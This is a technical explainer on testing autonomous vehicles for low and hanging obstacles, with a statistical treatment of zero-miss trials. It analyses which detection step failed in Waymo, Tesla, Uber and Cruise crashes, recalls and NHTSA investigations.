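Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see whether the system can handle it. A developer can disconnect a lidar, delay its data by 50 milliseconds, tilt a camera by 1° or cover a lens with mud, and then repeat the obstacle tests at each height. Testing every height is necessary because a fault that hardly affects detecting a car may hide a curb completely. Faults in shared parts matter most. For example, cutting the power to one computer shows whether its backup has a separate supply.

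The results to record in each test are whether the car detected the fault, how long that took, and whether it then avoided the obstacle. If a car with a dirty camera avoids a chain but never detects the dirt, it may have avoided the chain by luck.

Even a perfect series of tests proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

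```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3 / n
```

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The trials have to be independent and resemble what the vehicle will meet on the road. Driving toward the same chain 300 times in the same light may be little better than doing it once. Pooling different obstacles also hides weaknesses. If a developer runs 3,000 trials without a miss, split equally among ten kinds of obstacle, the upper bound on the miss rate for each kind is only 1 in 100.

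The same rule shows how much testing Mobileye's argument needs. Suppose one channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, or about 60 in 60,000 encounters. If the other channel detects all 60, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of the obstacles the first misses. That puts the joint miss rate below about 1 in 20,000, the same bound the developer would get from testing the complete system in 60,000 encounters without a miss. Separate channels can still make the vehicle safer, but showing that they rarely fail together takes about as many encounters as testing the complete system.

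No test track can provide 60,000 varied encounters, so developers also use simulation and recorded drives. Simulation can easily vary obstacle height, light and weather, but its results are weak evidence if a simulated chain returns more laser light than a real one. Road miles are realistic, but a million miles without hitting a chain is evidence only that the collision rate is below one per 333,000 miles, and a major software update may make the earlier miles less relevant.

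ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality," covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed lidar or a computer fault. A chain that lies between the beams of a working lidar falls under ISO 21448, as does a radar that correctly measures a bridge echo but can't determine that the bridge is overhead.

The standard requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should run targeted tests for known hazards, such as a chain at 60 centimeters in low sun, and use varied road driving and simulation to search for unknown ones. The standard doesn't specify obstacle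 heights or an acceptable miss rate, so the developer has to justify both. It also requires monitoring after the vehicle goes into service, so if a car hits a type of gate nobody had considered, the developer should add it to the known hazards and test every vehicle with the same sensors against it.

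## What crashes, investigations and recalls show

Cars in service have already hit many of the obstacles that the official tests leave out, including chains, gates, short bollards and the side of a trailer. Designers can learn from such a crash only if they find out which step failed, because a planning error and a chain that returned no signal need different fixes. Public records often lack the detail needed to tell these failures apart.

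### Finding the step that failed

Five questions, asked in order, locate the failure:

1. Was the obstacle within the field of view of a working sensor? If not, it was outside coverage.
2. Did any sensor receive a usable signal from it? If not, it was unseen.
3. Did the software place it at roughly the right distance and height? If not, it was misplaced.
4. Did it stay in the data until the car planned its path? If not, a filter or threshold discarded it.
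5. Did the car respond properly? If not, the obstacle was seen but mishandled.

Answering these questions requires raw sensor data, the software's list or map of obstacles, and the path the car planned, all of which NHTSA can demand. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each listed incident and to provide video of the 30 seconds before each crash, the planned paths, and any further views of the perception software's output that explained the car's behavior. But Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the evidence that would settle a case may exist without being public.

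Outsiders therefore have to work from clues. A car that slows or stops before hitting something has probably detected it. If the manufacturer fixes the problem with software alone, the existing sensors were probably collecting enough data. Both clues can mislead, since a car may slow for something else, and an update can keep cars away from a place without improving detection.

The table gives the answers that the evidence below supports for the main cases.

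| Case | Most likely failure | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Misplaced, discarded or mishandled | Which of these, and whether some chains were unseen |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Seen but mishandled | How the error got through testing |
| Tesla Summon, snow on cameras | Outside the coverage of a working camera | Little |
| Tesla Summon, gates and bollards | Several kinds | The split between them, and each car's sensors |
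| Tesla robotaxi, plastic posts, 2026 | Probably seen but mishandled | Why it drove on, and whether a remote operator was involved |
| Tesla, crossing trailer, 2016 | Unseen, misplaced or discarded | Which of these |
| Uber, pedestrian, 2018 | Seen but mishandled | Little |

### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 fifth-generation driving systems because cars running the older software had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, and Waymo reported the other nine. Nobody was injured, and Government Technology describes the collisions as low-speed.

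These vehicles carried cameras, lidar and radar, but the combination didn't prevent the collisions. Waymo attributes them to the way its system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS (automated driving system) responded to the detection". That wording could cover an obstacle the software detected too late, located incorrectly or classified as safe to drive through. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) describes the update as improving "detection and avoidance", which doesn't identify the cause either.

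Waymo's remedy changed only the software, and Waymo says this significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The existing sensors were therefore probably receiving a usable signal in many of these encounters, and the old software was losing or misusing it. The sensors may still have missed some of the 16 chains and gates. The evidence also has a small gap because the report doesn't list the software version of the car in the last collision, on December 11, 2024. Waymo was installing the new software from November 7 to December 26.

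Waymo's recall covered all 1,212 systems that ran the old software, whether or not they had hit anything. It required no further work, because Waymo had finished updating the fleet four months before its safety board decided to file the recall.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo in May 2024 with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Later that month, the agency wrote to Waymo that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That description sets out the standard Waymo's cars should meet but doesn't explain why they failed, because an object that is obvious to a person can still return very little laser light or sound. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls.

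### Waymo's pole, flood and construction-zone recalls

The clearest case of a detected obstacle that the software misjudged is a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. An empty Waymo car hit it in May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
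- The perception system gave it a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- It was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby made the car steer away.

The last condition could explain how testing missed the error. If a trash can stood beside a pole, the car would avoid both and pass the test. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary published on an autonomous-vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and that pulling over exposed the problem. It also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Any software that sorts obstacles into those a car can hit and those it must avoid runs the same risk, because a car can detect an object correctly and still hit it if the software mislabels it.

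Waymo's first crash report on the same collision has none of these details. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* records that the front of the car touched a pole on the right side of the alley while the car was driving itself. A reader couldn't tell from that account whether the pole was in a blind zone or the car made a bad decision. The recall report, filed 20 days after the crash, provided the information needed to distinguish the two.

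In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road but drove on at reduced speed. The car may also have lacked a depth measurement, since a camera or lidar can detect the surface of muddy water without measuring how deep it is. Waymo's interim fix was to keep cars away from places and weather with a high flood risk.

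Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles for entering freeway construction zones is harder to classify. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs, a perception failure, and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the zone. A car can detect every cone and still fail to recognize the zone if it treats the gaps between cones as open road.

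### Low and hanging objects in Waymo's crash reports

Some obstacles appear in individual crash reports but never led to a recall. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The published accounts are short, but the speed and the type of object sometimes narrow down the possible causes.

In December 2024, a Waymo car traveling at 24 mph hit what appeared to be an aluminum tool box in the middle of its lane at an underpass, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report. If the car braked at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, it would have needed about 15 meters to stop. At that distance, a lidar with beams 0.1° apart would have put about 11 scan lines on a box 30 centimeters tall. If the box was that tall, it was probably within coverage and large enough to detect, unless its metal reflected the laser away.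 The bridge overhead could also have added a strong radar echo. The report doesn't describe what any sensor measured.

In August 2025, a Waymo car traveling at 29 mph hit a fallen utility line that was hanging in its lane (Platform Aeronaut). The car needed about 21 meters to stop. At that distance, a line 2 centimeters thick spans 0.06°, so a level stretch could fit between the lidar's beams. The crash happened at 8:14 p.m., after sunset in Phoenix, which would have made the line harder for the cameras to detect. A utility line is a much harder target than the tool box, so it is more plausible that the sensors missed it.

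In February 2025, a car's front tire touched a string trimmer lying on the ground as the car passed landscapers in a parking lot (Platform Aeronaut). The car had slowed for the workers, so it had evidently detected them, but a trimmer is low enough to sit in a blind zone or be classified as something the car can drive over. In June 2026, another car backed into a pole at 1 mph while entering a parking stall (Platform Aeronaut). Most poles are tall enough for rear sensors to detect, so a small position error or a poorly planned path seems a more likely cause than a gap in sensor coverage.

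### Tesla's Smart Summon

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Summon feature is the best public record of low-speed collisions with short bollards and gates. Summon is a supervised Level 2 system that moves the car through a parking lot while the user watches and controls it from a phone. The user can stop the car by releasing a button.

NHTSA opened the investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) describes four initial incidents in which cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. When the agency closed the case in April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports no injuries and lists parking gates, adjacent parked cars and short bollards as the most frequent impacts. The agency says incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If there were two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600.

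NHTSA attributes almost all of these incidents to the system or the user failing to fully detect or respond to the surroundings, usually early in a session, but it doesn't say how many of the cars failed to detect the obstacle. It notes that the app didn't show users a full 360-degree view. The timing also fits the trouble cameras have just after a car sets off, when the car has few earlier images and no stored record of a bollard hidden by its own body.

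The cause is clearer in two crashes in snowy parking lots. Snow blocked some or all of the forward cameras' view, Summon didn't detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The users could have noticed the blockage in the app's camera feed, but neither stopped the car, so a supervisor is not a reliable backup for a blocked sensor.

In another incident, a car didn't yield to a gate arm across a garage exit. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation, four of them to improve the detection of blocked cameras. In February 2025, it also introduced a more detailed occupancy network to improve the response to moving gates. In November, it added object detections from a separate neural network. Tesla evidently saw room to improve perception as well as planning, and the November update suggests that the occupancy network alone still missed some objects.

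The investigation can't show whether Tesla's removal of ultrasonic sensors made these crashes more likely. It covered about 2.6 million vehicles from model years 2016 to 2025, some with the sensors and some without, but NHTSA's summary doesn't break down the crashes or the Summon sessions by hardware. A fair comparison would need both breakdowns, because cars without the sensors could account for more crashes if their owners simply used Summon more often.

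NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor, and stated that this wasn't a finding that no defect exists.

### The Tesla robotaxi in Austin

In August 2026, a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, Texas, driving through a row of plastic posts that marked off a curb extension. Nobody was in the driver's seat. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and then drove into the posts.

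The car stopped repeatedly, so it probably detected the posts at least some of the time. 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026) adds that street images show posts there since at least February 2024, so the barrier wasn't new. The software may have misunderstood the lane layout or decided that it could safely push through the posts. Or it may have detected them from farther back and then lost them as they passed below the cameras' view. The video doesn't show which explanation is right or whether a remote operator intervened.

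In a later Tesla case, in September 2026, an automated Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). A pothole is below the road surface, so an occupancy network that marks only filled space would not mark it. The report doesn't establish whether the car detected the pothole.

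### Teslas that drove under crossing trailers

The best-known collision with an overhanging object happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove under the side of a trailer crossing the highway. The trailer tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's cruise speed was set to 74 mph. A lamp below the trailer's side rail scraped the rear of the car's hood, about 3 feet (0.9 meters) above the road.

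At that speed, the car needed about 108 meters to stop under the braking assumptions used here. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, in which the car would have traveled about 230 meters. At 108 meters, a trailer edge 1 meter above the ground is only 0.3° above a bumper radar, so a lack of vertical coverage is an unlikely explanation.

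Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* found that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and didn't brake. Tesla said that Autopilot hadn't detected the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. The sun was high and behind the car, which rules out direct glare but fits Tesla's account of a bright trailer with little contrast. Low contrast would explain the camera's failure but not the radar's. A truck crossing the road has almost no speed along the car's path, so a stationary-object filter could have discarded it as it would a bridge, but the findings don't establish whether that happened. NHTSA also noted that emergency braking systems of that period weren't designed to work reliably in crossing-path collisions.

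According to ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB also found that Tesla's design permitted that overreliance. Designers can use this finding to improve driver monitoring, but not to identify which sensing step to fix.

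The collision also reveals a problem with detecting impacts. The airbags didn't deploy when the car passed under the trailer, most likely because the car lost so little speed. They deployed 8.4 seconds later, when the car hit a utility pole. A Level 4 vehicle that relies on a sudden change in speed to detect a collision could therefore hit an overhanging edge and keep driving.

In March 2019, another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof (NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*). The truck was moving at about 11 mph. The similarity to the earlier crash shows that the hazard remained, but a different failure could have led to the same outcome.

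### The Uber and Cruise cases

An Uber test vehicle with lidar, radar and cameras hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB, the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when it was roughly 100 meters away. It could have stopped from its speed of 45 mph in 44 meters, so more sensors wouldn't necessarily have prevented her death.

The software classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the impact but never predicted her path correctly. Fortune (2019) reports that the radar detected her first and that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

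The system determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It was too late to stop, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Hard braking could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 28 mph, under the same braking assumptions as before. Instead, the system relied on the human operator, who was looking down until about a second before the crash. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system could have been a separate safeguard, but it was designed to switch off during automated testing.

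This is a strong argument for treating any solid object in or near the path as a hazard while the software classifies it, because the object is still there when its label changes from "vehicle" to "bicyclist".

The five questions apply twice to the 2023 Cruise crash, first to the moments before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian and then to the moments before it dragged her. Before the dragging, she could have been outside the coverage of every sensor, or the software could have recorded that she had disappeared and still moved the car. These failures need different fixes. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* mentions her serious injuries but gives no cause, so it supports neither explanation.

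### Phantom braking investigations

On June 29, 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y without requiring any action. The agency had opened the investigation with 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). By the end, it covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reported incidents (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency identified no collisions.

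Drivers typically said their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Losing 20 mph in three seconds takes an average deceleration of 3 m/s², which is more than the 2.5 m/s² of added braking at which a car fails the false-alarm tests in FMVSS 127. Those tests cover automatic emergency braking, however, and these events involved cruise control and Autopilot.

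Many complaints about phantom braking mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests the cameras were involved. NHTSA also found that some patterns in the data coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar didn't end phantom braking and may have made it worse for a time. But complaints also rose after a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so their number doesn't measure how often phantom braking occurred.

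Tesla released updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Part of the decline is probably due to better software, but owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had learned to expect.

### Why raw counts can't rank companies

Calculating a collision rate requires a measure of exposure, and the public record seldom contains the right one. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. All 16 collisions in the chain and gate recall happened before then, so the rate was at least one per 6.25 million miles. Designers would find the rate per chain or gate encountered more useful. That rate would be at least 1 in 625 if the cars met one every 10,000 miles, but could be as low as 1 in 6,250 if they met one every 1,000 miles.

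Mileage can still help check a fix. If the cars drive two million miles a week and go a little over nine weeks without such a collision, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one per 6.25 million miles. This assumes that the cars keep driving in similar places and that Waymo learns of every contact.

Smaller fleets provide much less evidence. In July 2026, a Tesla executive called the company's robotaxi safety record "impeccable" after 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to 凤凰网. A fleet that hit chains and gates once per 6.25 million miles would average only 0.06 such collisions in 380,000 miles, so having none would show almost nothing about how well it avoids them.

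Reporting duties also differ. When NHTSA opened the Summon investigation, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, which covers publicly accessible roads. Tesla says the feature is intended for parking lots and private property. Of the 159 incidents in the final count, 142 came from Tesla's own records and 17 from complaints to NHTSA. Waymo, by contrast, filed a report when a car touched a pole at 1 mph. Comparing companies by crash reports alone would make the one that reports more minor contacts look less safe.

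The number of incidents also depends on how long investigators look, so a rising count doesn't by itself mean the cars became more dangerous. The Waymo investigation began with 22 reports and ended with 367, 109 of them crashes and one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

Published narratives leave out details that a designer needs. Waymo's reports omit exact dates and street names, and Platform Aeronaut's copy of one follow-up report has a passage redacted because it may contain confidential business information. Without the location, nobody outside the company can measure the gate's height or check whether a crest hid it.

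Near misses are the largest gap in the public record. Eleven of the 31 incidents in NHTSA's May 2024 letter to Waymo came from online content, including videos, and a passenger's video made the case of the Austin posts public. When an empty car stops 5 centimeters from a chain at night, there is no passenger to film it. The developer has to find such events in its own logs, for example by searching for sudden stops and for obstacles first detected inside the stopping distance. That search will still miss a chain that no sensor detected and that the car avoided only because its route turned a meter before it.
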